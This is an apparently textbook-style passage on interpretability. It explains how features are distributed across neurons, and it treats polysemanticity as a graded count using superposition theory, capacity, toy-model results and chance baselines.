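# How Features Are Spread Across Neurons, and Polysemanticity as a Count of Features per Neuron

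## Neurons, features and the count that defines polysemanticity

A neuron in an artificial neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a well-known example in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images they synthesised to excite it strongly showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shape common to cats and cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

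The three kinds of input in one case and four in the other are informal counts. Making them exact requires defining what a neuron is, what it responds to, and how strong a response must be to count.

### Neurons and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. In an image network, the usual unit is a channel, which applies the same detector everywhere in the image.

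Current language models are mostly transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Many of their neurons sit in MLP blocks, short for multi-layer perceptron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard block as

Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the vector that arrives at one token position. The matrix W₁ maps h to a larger vector with one entry per neuron, σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero), and W₂ maps the result back to the original size. The neurons are the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁), so each neuron has input weights in W₁ and output weights in W₂.

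Many recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. Anyone comparing counts across models needs to know whether neurons were split this way.

Counting features per neuron makes sense only where the neurons are more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The neurons in an MLP block meet this condition because the activation function σ acts on each one separately. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, has no such function. Its coordinates could be rotated without changing what the network computes, but the rotation would change the number of features counted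 per coordinate.

### Features and their directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, such as "this text is French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the usual model. A layer's activations are a weighted sum with one term per feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

The number fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in the input. The vector wᵢ is its feature direction, a pattern over the layer's m neurons with one entry for each neuron.

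This linear model is an assumption. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and plays a causal role in its expression, and they cite representations that no single direction captures. They regard the linear model as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The count below depends on this model because it uses the entries of wᵢ.

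In a model with one MLP layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues recovered a feature that is active on Arabic script. Its direction has 27 entries of magnitude 0.1 or more, and the three largest in magnitude are negative, so the feature pushes those neurons' activations down. The feature is hard to find by looking at individual neurons. When the researchers searched the 20 inputs that most excite each neuron in the layer, they found Arabic script for only one neuron, in one of its 20 inputs.

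### The table and its summing rule

We can arrange the feature directions as the columns of a table with one row per neuron. A neuron's feature count is the number of entries in its row whose magnitude is at least a chosen threshold. Counting the entries in a column the same way gives the number of neurons that the feature uses.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of two neurons. Both neurons represent car wheels. Neuron A also represents cat ears and clock faces, while neuron B also represents dumbbells and dog noses. Each neuron represents three features, so there are six neuron-feature pairs. Counting by feature gives the same total, because the car wheel is represented by two neurons and the other four features by one each.

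The totals must agree, because both procedures count the same marks. Write cₙ for the count of neuron n and sᵢ for the number of neurons that feature i uses. Then

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d

Dividing by m gives the average feature count, which equals the ratio of features to neurons, d/m, times the average number of neurons per feature. This average doesn't depend on which neurons the features use. A layer can have the same high average whether every neuron has an equal feature count or a few neurons account for most of the total.

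An invented layer of four neurons and six features shows the uneven case. The threshold is 0.3.

| Neuron | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | Feature count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 6 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.71 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 4 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 1 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Neurons per feature | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 in all |

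The average is three, although no neuron has a count of three. Four neurons form six pairs, so the six features could each take a different pair. Every neuron would then have a count of three, and the average would be unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports this even arrangement in small trained networks, in a regime where each of ten features corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron carries four features.

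The counts also depend on the threshold. At 0.7, the counts in the invented layer fall to 3, 2, 1 and 1. The summing rule still holds, with a total of seven, but neuron A stands out much less. Using a threshold also assumes that the columns have similar lengths, since doubling a feature direction doubles its entries and can raise the counts without any change in the network.

The average count can be large in a real layer. Bricken and colleagues focused on 4,096 features for their 512 neurons. If every feature had 27 entries above the threshold, as the Arabic feature does, the average neuron would have a count of 216. In *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, Anders (2024) used a stricter rule on a small language model trained on children's stories, counting only the main neuron in each feature's direction. Under that rule, each feature adds one to a single neuron's count, so the average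 is the number of features divided by the number of neurons. Even so, one neuron was the main one for more than 400 features.

### A yes-or-no word and a graded count

Much of the literature uses "polysemantic" as a yes-or-no term. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and interventions on those activations affect the behaviour tied to each concept. A neuron that meets these conditions for two concepts gets the same label as one that meets them for two hundred. In terms of the table, a monosemantic neuron has a count of one, and a polysemantic neuron has a count of two or more, provided that the features are unrelated. Deciding what makes two features distinct is a separate and difficult problem.

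Counting the features a neuron represents is one way to measure how polysemantic it is. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes neurons that go from monosemantic to representing a few features, and then gradually more, as the features become rarer in the data. Labeling neurons only as monosemantic or polysemantic captures just the first of these changes. Olah and colleagues point to a practical problem that grows with the count. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, compared with five if one of the neurons has only one meaning.

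Grading how polysemantic a neuron is still involves subjective choices. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes that nobody can directly observe the feature directions of a real model, so researchers use proxies such as a neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest. The result then depends on the inputs, the procedure and how finely one divides meanings. A count of features depends on the same choices, so the statement that a neuron "has seven features" is incomplete without the rule used to count them.

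### Where the idea comes from

The idea of polysemanticity is older than the word. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local schemes, which give each entity its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. The columns of the table show the patterns, and the rows show the entities each unit helps represent. The paper valued this sharing because it produces generalisation. For example, if the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas do. Hinton had already simulated a simple version for a 1981 book chapter, "Implementing semantic networks in parallel hardware" (listed in the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit's *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications*).

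Researchers working on image networks instead started with what trained neurons respond to. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) called neurons "multifaceted" when very different images activate them. Their method clusters the images that activate a neuron, averages the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre, and uses that average as the starting point for a synthetic image that excites the neuron. For the "grocery store" output neuron, the method produced images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront viewed from the car park.

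Most of their examples are facets of one class, which is weaker than polysemanticity as defined here. The distinction is not always clear, since the network labelled some of its synthetic grocery-store images "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store". The number of facets is also not a feature count, because the experimenters set the number of clusters in advance, at ten for the output neurons. Black and colleagues nevertheless cite the supplement to this paper and a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues as perhaps the first to explicitly identify neurons with several unrelated features in image classifiers. Neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity.

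### Polysemanticity and superposition

Superposition is a claim about feature directions, though some discussions of polysemantic neurons treat it as the same thing as polysemanticity. Under the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, a set of features is in superposition when each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with at least one other's, and a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a stated error. This typically happens when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because a space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

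A two-feature example from the same survey separates the concepts. Take two neurons and two features, with each feature on its own neuron: w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Both neurons have a count of one. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, so that w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The activations become

h₁ = 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and h₂ = 0.71(f₁ + f₂)

Each row of the table now has two large entries, so both neurons have a count of two. The inner product of the feature directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, as before, and we can recover the features as f₁ = 0.71(h₁ + h₂) and f₂ = 0.71(h₂ − h₁). The layer has lost no information and its feature directions do not overlap, so there is no superposition, even though both neurons are polysemantic. A much smaller rotation can also make both neurons polysemantic. After a rotation by an angle θ, the smaller entry in each column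 is sin θ, which passes a threshold of 0.1 at just under six degrees.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) states that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are as many neurons as features, if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. In some layers, however, rotating the features this way loses information. If a ReLU followed the two neurons, it would set h₁ to zero whenever f₂ exceeded f₁, and the output would no longer determine both feature values. This is one reason to expect some alignment between features and neurons in an MLP block.

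Bricken and colleagues describe another route to polysemanticity, which does lose information. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. There is again no superposition, because no decoder can distinguish the two features that activate the neuron.

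Superposition always puts at least two features on some neuron, though perhaps with entries too small to pass the threshold. This is because the inner product of two feature directions is a sum over neurons, which can be non-zero only if at least one neuron has a non-zero entry for both features. If features outnumber neurons and each feature passes the threshold on at least one neuron, the average count is greater than one, because the counts add up to at least the number of features. Neither argument establishes how high the counts go or how unevenly they are distributed. A high count is also only weak evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues warn that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition in large language models, which they class as a hypothesis.

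### Estimating the table: SAEs, transcoders and latents

Researchers know the table for a toy model because they chose its features, but they have to estimate it for a trained network, usually with one of two learned tools.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. An encoder computes a strength for each direction, most of which are zero, and a decoder adds up the directions weighted by their strengths. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total of the strengths, and the second penalty keeps the number of active directions small. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on eight billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer. When an SAE is trained on MLP activations, each column of its decoder has one entry per neuron, so the decoder is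 an estimate of the whole neuron-by-feature table.

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the MLP block itself. It predicts the block's output from the block's input, again using a long list of units, few of which are active at once. Its units therefore have input and output weights, as neurons do, instead of a column of entries over the neurons, so the natural comparison is between one unit and one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them in 13 publicly available transcoders and found a distinct group of units whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (1 would mean an identical direction). They call these units "neuron features"; the term used here is neuron-aligned latents.

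A latent is one entry in the list learned by an SAE or a transcoder. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is only an estimate of a feature and can be a poor one. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE can score well on standard tests while splitting one feature into several latents, and that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several such tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined one large transcoder and found that neurons with any matching latent had a median of two, typically one for each sign of the activation, with an occasional duplicate. Counting latents would assign two features to a neuron with two matching latents, whether or not the network represents two unrelated things there.

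## Why important features get their own neuron and others share

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. If a layer has fewer neurons than there are useful features, a feature may get its own neuron, share neurons with other features, or be left out of the layer. Leaving a feature out raises the loss on inputs where it would have helped. Sharing raises the loss when one feature's activity distorts the value read out for another, an effect called interference.

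For a network without activation functions, *Toy Models of Superposition* writes the two costs as

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The importance Iᵢ is the weight of errors on feature i in the loss. A dropped feature has wᵢ = 0 and adds Iᵢ to the first sum. The second sum grows with the overlap between feature directions. In a linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. A ReLU on the output changes this because it removes the interference completely when only one feature is present and its overlap with another is negative.

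### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two independent features and a layer with a single dimension h. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A dedicated code stores only the first feature, h = f₁, and always outputs 0 for the second. A shared code stores the difference, h = f₁ − f₂, and reads the features out as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

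| f₁, f₂ | Probability | Shared h | Shared read-out | Squared error, shared | Squared error, dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

The expected error, or risk, is each error weighted by its probability, which comes to 2p² for the shared code and p for the dedicated one. Sharing has the lower risk when p is below one half. At p = 0.1 the risks are 0.02 and 0.1, and at p = 0.01 they are 0.0002 and 0.01, a fiftyfold difference.

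The crossover depends on the read-out. Shi and colleagues point out that the dedicated code does better if it outputs the missing feature's average, p, instead of 0. Its risk then falls to p(1 − p), and the crossover moves down to one third. If the shared code can also output its best guess when h = 0, sharing is again better for every p below one half.

Adding importances to the same calculation shows why the important features are the ones with room to themselves. Suppose errors on the two features carry weights I₁ and I₂, with I₁ the larger. The dedicated code now costs I₂p and the shared code (I₁ + I₂)p², so sharing is better only when

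p < I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

With equal importances, this threshold is again one half. If the first feature is nine times as important as the second, sharing helps only when p is below 0.1, because each collision now damages the more important feature for the sake of the less important one.

The term p² also assumes that the features occur independently. Two features that never occur together can share the dimension without error, while two that always occur together would produce an error of 2p, twice the error from dropping one. The trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* follow this pattern. With four features in two dimensions, pairs that never occur together point in opposite directions, and pairs that always occur together are at right angles. So the features that share a neuron need not be a random sample of the layer's features.

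The shared code does not carry over to an MLP block, because it needs h to go negative and a ReLU neuron's output can't be negative. Features that share ReLU neurons therefore need a code spread over several neurons.

### Ten features in five neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained a network with such neurons to reproduce its own input:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x has ten features, and the hidden layer has five neurons. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The importance of feature i is 0.75ⁱ, so each feature is three quarters as important as the one before it. Small networks of this kind often converge to poor solutions, so for each setting the researchers trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

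The table shows how the solutions change as features become rarer. The last column gives the number of features that switch each neuron on, calculated from the codes the paper describes.

| Probability that a feature is present | Arrangement | Features represented | Feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Five features, one neuron each | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Three dedicated neurons; three features in two neurons | 6 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
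| 0.15 | Two dedicated neurons; five features in three neurons | 7 | 1, 1, and three neurons with no simple code |
| 0.12 | One dedicated neuron; six features in four neurons | 7 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | Eight features in five neurons | 8 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 0.04 or less | Each feature a pair of neurons | 10 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features keep their own neurons and the next three share two. Up to scale, the input weights of the sharing features are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the ReLU, the first of these features activates both neurons, the second only the left one and the third only the right one, which is a binary code. Counting features by their weights would give each of the two neurons three features, although only two make it fire.

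At 0.12, one of the four sharing neurons separates the more important features from the less important ones. Each of the three more important features then uses two of the remaining three neurons, and each less important feature uses a single neuron. The solution for eight features extends this code by one neuron.

Every neuron has one feature when features are common and four when they are very rare. In the middle of the table, the most important features each have their own neuron, while the others share neurons in the same layer.

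This network has a weakness, noted in the paper. It doesn't need the hidden ReLU to copy its input, so training tends to work around the ReLU. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network uses it to shift all its neurons into the positive range, where they behave linearly. With enough features, it gets the same effect without a bias.

### When the layer has to compute something

To avoid that problem, the same researchers trained a network on a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each input. Features now range from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a feature needs two neurons if it doesn't share them with other features. The network had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing, and each feature was a fifth less important than the one before it.

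All neurons stayed monosemantic when features were present at least 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic, and these carried features of low importance. More neurons became highly polysemantic as features became rarer, and at 0.1% the whole layer was. The result at 3% is closer to the pattern of interest when counting features in a real layer, in which many neurons have one feature and a few have a great many.

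Some of the neurons that shared features used unequal weights. In the paper's illustration, a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes them on with output weights ½ and 2, respectively. Both features come through at full strength, since each one's input and output weights multiply to a magnitude of 1. But A leaks into the output for B with strength 2 × 2 = 4, while B leaks into the output for A with strength only ¼. Whenever A would disturb the output for B, another neuron pushes that output far below zero, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. With a threshold of 1, a count of such a neuron's features would include only A if it used the input weights and only B if it used the output weights.

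### Capacity: how much of a dimension a feature gets

Between a dedicated dimension and none at all there are many degrees of sharing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure them with the capacity of a feature:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. If wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, the only nonzero term is (wᵢ·wᵢ)² = |wᵢ|⁴, so the capacity is 1. Each overlap with another direction adds to the denominator and lowers the capacity. A feature that the layer does not represent has capacity 0 by convention.

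Take three directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. Each pair has the inner product cos 120° = −½, so for every feature

C = 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3

The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. Two opposite directions on a line get ½ each, which adds up to 1. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so features share a limited amount of capacity. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) found that trained toy models use nearly all of it, with totals approximately equal to the number of hidden dimensions across 3,200 runs.

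Capacity and feature count can't be converted into each other. If the three directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a feature counts toward a neuron when the absolute value of its entry is above 0.3, the two neurons have counts of three and two. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, −0.97), and the counts become two and two. The rotation leaves each feature's capacity at 2/3.

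### Dedicated, shared or ignored

Scherlis and colleagues then ask how a layer should divide its capacity among features. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more capacity. If two features that share dimensions had different marginal benefits, moving a little capacity from the one with the lower benefit to the other would reduce the loss, so at the optimum all such features have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that common level at capacity 1, and no capacity if it is already below that level at capacity 0.

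Sharing also requires diminishing returns on capacity. If each increase in a feature's capacity helped more than the last, it would be best to give one feature full capacity before giving any to another, and every feature's capacity would be 0 or 1.

Which case applies depends on the data, and the authors work this out for a network that squares the values of its neurons and adds them up. Its target is Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

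(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. The formula still penalizes errors on the features themselves and interference between them. Both sums have weight 2 when k = 3. When k is above 3, errors on the features count for more than interference, and sharing becomes worthwhile.

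For k above 3, the best allocation is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)λ) − 2 / (k − 3)

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. The cutoff λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Features with importance of at least λ get a dedicated dimension, those at or below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between share. If k is 3 or less, there is no range in between. The most important features take one dimension each until none are left.

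For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and k = 11, and four features have importances 2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The cutoff is λ = 1, and the capacities are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With k below 3, the capacities would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. The third feature has capacity at k = 11 only because the second has less than a full dimension.

Rarer features have higher kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when present, its kurtosis is k = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, k is 18, and a feature can share a dimension if it has at least 2/17, or about 12%, of the importance it would need to get its own. Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold of 3 to other networks, because it is specific to this loss and to independent, centred features.

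Scherlis and colleagues tested the three-way pattern by training networks with six features and three neurons, varying the importance of one feature. By their formulas, at k = 18 that feature should get its own dimension once it is about 2.1 times as important as each of the others, and should not be represented at all below about 0.18 times. Networks with quadratic, ReLU and GELU activations (GELU is a smoothed ReLU) all showed the same general pattern. The basic toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which only compresses and recovers its input, did not fully fit this pattern. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, so high importance doesn't guarantee a dedicated dimension, though it makes one more likely.

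A feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. The squaring network's output depends only on the inner products between feature directions, so the network has no privileged basis, and a feature with capacity 1 may be spread over all its neurons. In the ten-feature network, the hidden ReLU favors aligning features with individual neurons.

The number of features per neuron also depends on how the features that share neurons are grouped, so two layers with the same capacities can have very different counts. Scherlis and colleagues show that any layer that uses all its capacity splits its features into blocks, with no interference between blocks. If the blocks are small, the neurons can be chosen so that each neuron carries only a few features, but a large block forces many features onto each neuron. The squaring network formed one large block, while the compression network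 formed many small ones.

### What to expect in a layer

If a real layer follows this logic, its neurons should fall into at least two groups. Some will have a count of one and carry the features that matter most to the loss, while others will have higher counts and carry the rest. Dedicating neurons to single features also raises the counts of the remaining neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons hold 5,000 features and each feature uses two neurons, so the average count is 10. If 200 of the features instead get one neuron each to themselves, the other 4,800 must fit into 800 neurons, and the average count there rises to 12.

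The theory is less informative about how evenly features are divided among the neurons that represent several. In the ten-feature network, the division was perfectly even in every case where the code was simple enough to read.

In most of these models, the experimenter sets each feature's importance. In real data, importance depends partly on how often a feature occurs. Features can share a layer more easily when all of them are rare, but a feature that is rarer than the others is more likely to be left out. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the basic compression model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them present at a time. Narrow layers dropped some features entirely, although all the features had identical statistics, and wider layers represented more until none were missing. The two-feature calculation explains this when extended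 to many features. Dropping a feature adds loss proportional to p, the probability that it is present, while keeping it adds loss roughly proportional to p² divided by the width of the layer. Sharing therefore adds little loss if all features are rare. But when Guo and colleagues made some features rarer than others, the rare ones were the last to be represented and the common ones took up more dimensions.

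Training settings also affect how many features a model represents. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the same kind of model either dropped some features or represented all of them, depending on the weight decay, a term that normally shrinks the weights during training.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses a similar budget argument to predict what happens in larger layers. If a feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β), with β above 1, the number of features that nearly have their own neuron grows as the number of neurons to the power 1/β. With β = 2, a layer four times as wide has only twice as many such features, so nearly dedicated neurons make up a smaller share of the layer. The paper's indirect measurements in language models of up to 30 billion parameters fit this trend.

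*Toy Models of Superposition* also points to InceptionV1, where the fraction of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears rather than edges, and these occur less often. This pattern fits the theory, but other explanations remain possible because nobody has measured how important or frequent the features in those layers are.

The calculations and toy experiments all assume known features, usually independent of one another and with known importances, but features in a trained language model are often correlated. The budget argument also explains only sharing that lowers the loss, but neurons can end up with several features even in a layer with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

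## How random starting weights put features on the same neuron

A network's weights start as small random numbers. By chance, some neurons respond slightly more than others to a given feature, and training strengthens the responses that help the network. If the same neuron initially responds most to two unrelated features, it can end up representing both, even when other neurons are available. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. They write that regularisation (here, a loss penalty that keeps activations small) and noise in the neurons can each make this overlap persist during training.

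### How two features lock onto one neuron

The group's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates the effect of regularisation in a network that copies its input:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh)

There are d features and m neurons, with m at least as large as d, so every feature could have its own neuron. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The loss is

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ]

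The first two terms penalise missing features and interference, as in the loss from *Toy Models of Superposition*, except that only positive inner products count as interference. In the third term, ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty makes the neurons compete for each feature. Leaving aside the second term and a constant factor, an entry of magnitude a changes at the rate

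(1 − |wᵢ|²)a − λ

Each entry grows in proportion to its size, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every entry. Suppose |wᵢ|² = 0.8 and λ = 0.01. An entry of 0.10 then grows at a rate of 0.010, while an entry of 0.03 shrinks at a rate of 0.004. Entries smaller than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²), which is 0.05 here, shrink. This threshold rises as |wᵢ|² approaches 1, so more entries fall below it until only one is left, which takes a training time of roughly 1/λ. The remaining entry is most likely the one that started largest.

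Two features have their largest starting entries on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two entries have the same sign, the inner product is positive and the second term of the loss shrinks them until one or both reach zero, which happens soon. If the signs are opposite, the inner product is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing pushes the features apart. One feature ends up with an entry of 1 on the neuron and the other with −1. This is the shared code h = f₁ − f₂ from the two-feature example, except that this layer has more neurons than it needs.

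There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

d² / (4m)

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons closely followed this formula. It gives 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest, which has 16 neurons per feature. Reducing this to one would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature, so widening a layer is an inefficient way to remove this kind of sharing.

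A trained neuron in this model represents at most two features, because among any three non-zero entries on a neuron, at least two have the same sign, and the loss pushes those two apart. The mechanism therefore explains why a neuron has a count of two when it could have had one, but not why some neurons have counts in the hundreds.

The result also depends on the assumption that no training input contains two features, which means that sharing a neuron never causes an error. In the discussion below *Incidental polysemanticity*, a reader predicted that the effect would shrink, perhaps to nothing, if features occurred together often and training ran for long enough. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. By the earlier risk calculation, sharing adds so little error when both features are rare that training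 would put little pressure on them to separate.

Another limitation is that few modern networks use the penalty. The toy model needs it because the hidden layer has no activation function and would otherwise lack a privileged basis. Activation functions might create a similar competition in ordinary MLP blocks, but the preliminary report does not test this. It also leaves open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is incidental or driven by the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron's polysemantic responses alone do not show which of these is the cause.

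### How uneven would chance make a layer?

If training only assigned each feature to a neuron at random, some neurons would still receive more features than others. The resulting distribution of features per neuron is the chance baseline. It assumes that each feature uses one neuron, that every neuron is equally likely to receive it, and that features are assigned independently.

Under these assumptions, the probability that a given neuron has exactly c features is binomial:

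P(c) = [d! / (c!(d − c)!)] (1/m)ᶜ (1 − 1/m)ᵈ⁻ᶜ

The mean is μ = d/m, and the variance is μ(1 − 1/m), which is almost the same number in a wide layer. The standard deviation is therefore close to √μ. For large m, the probability of no features is about e^(−μ) and the probability of exactly one is about μe^(−μ), so

P(two or more) ≈ 1 − (1 + μ)e^(−μ)

With 500 features and 1,000 neurons, μ is 0.5 and this probability is 0.090. The table gives the expected results for that layer and for one with 10,000 features.

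| 1,000 neurons | 500 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean feature count | 0.5 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Neurons with no feature | 607 | almost none |
| Neurons with two or more | 90 | nearly all |
| Count of the fullest neuron | about 4 | about 21 |

In the first layer, about 197 of the 500 features share a neuron, even though 607 neurons are empty. The formula d²/(4m) gives only 63 polysemantic neurons for the same layer because two features with the same sign do not stay on the same neuron in Lecomte and colleagues' network, whereas the chance baseline counts every collision.

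In the second layer, we expect about 1.6 neurons to have 21 or more features and about 0.7 to have 22 or more, so the fullest neuron most likely has 21. We expect the emptiest to have about two. A tenfold gap between a layer's fullest and emptiest neurons is therefore unsurprising, even if no neuron is special.

Each assumption affects the spread. Suppose half the neurons are three times as likely as the other half to receive a feature. With 10,000 features, the two halves average 15 and 5 features per neuron, and the standard deviation over the whole layer rises from 3.2 to 5.9. If instead all neurons are equally likely but the features come in groups of five, with each group landing on one neuron, the standard deviation is 7.1.

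The number of neurons per feature matters just as much. If each feature uses s different neurons chosen at random, the mean count is ds/m and the variance is d(s/m)(1 − s/m). For the layer of Bricken and colleagues, with the mean count of 216 estimated earlier, the standard deviation would be 14, or about 7% of the mean. In the layer where each of the 10,000 features uses one neuron, the standard deviation is 32% of the mean. So a baseline for measured counts has to use the same counting rule as the measurement.

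Some evidence suggests that collisions in language models are not all random. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find pairs of unrelated features that interfere with each other in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They then built interventions from interference patterns that both models shared, and these shifted the outputs of larger models from other families in predictable ways. If random starting weights alone determined which features collide, we wouldn't expect the patterns to carry over. But because they selected patterns that both models shared, we can't use the result to estimate what fraction of a model's collisions is due to chance.

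### Features that use a set of neurons

In trained networks, a feature often uses several neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies this in small networks trained on logical formulas, where the features are known in advance. Each feature is a clause, such as "x₃ AND x₁₁", and the formula is true if at least one clause is true.

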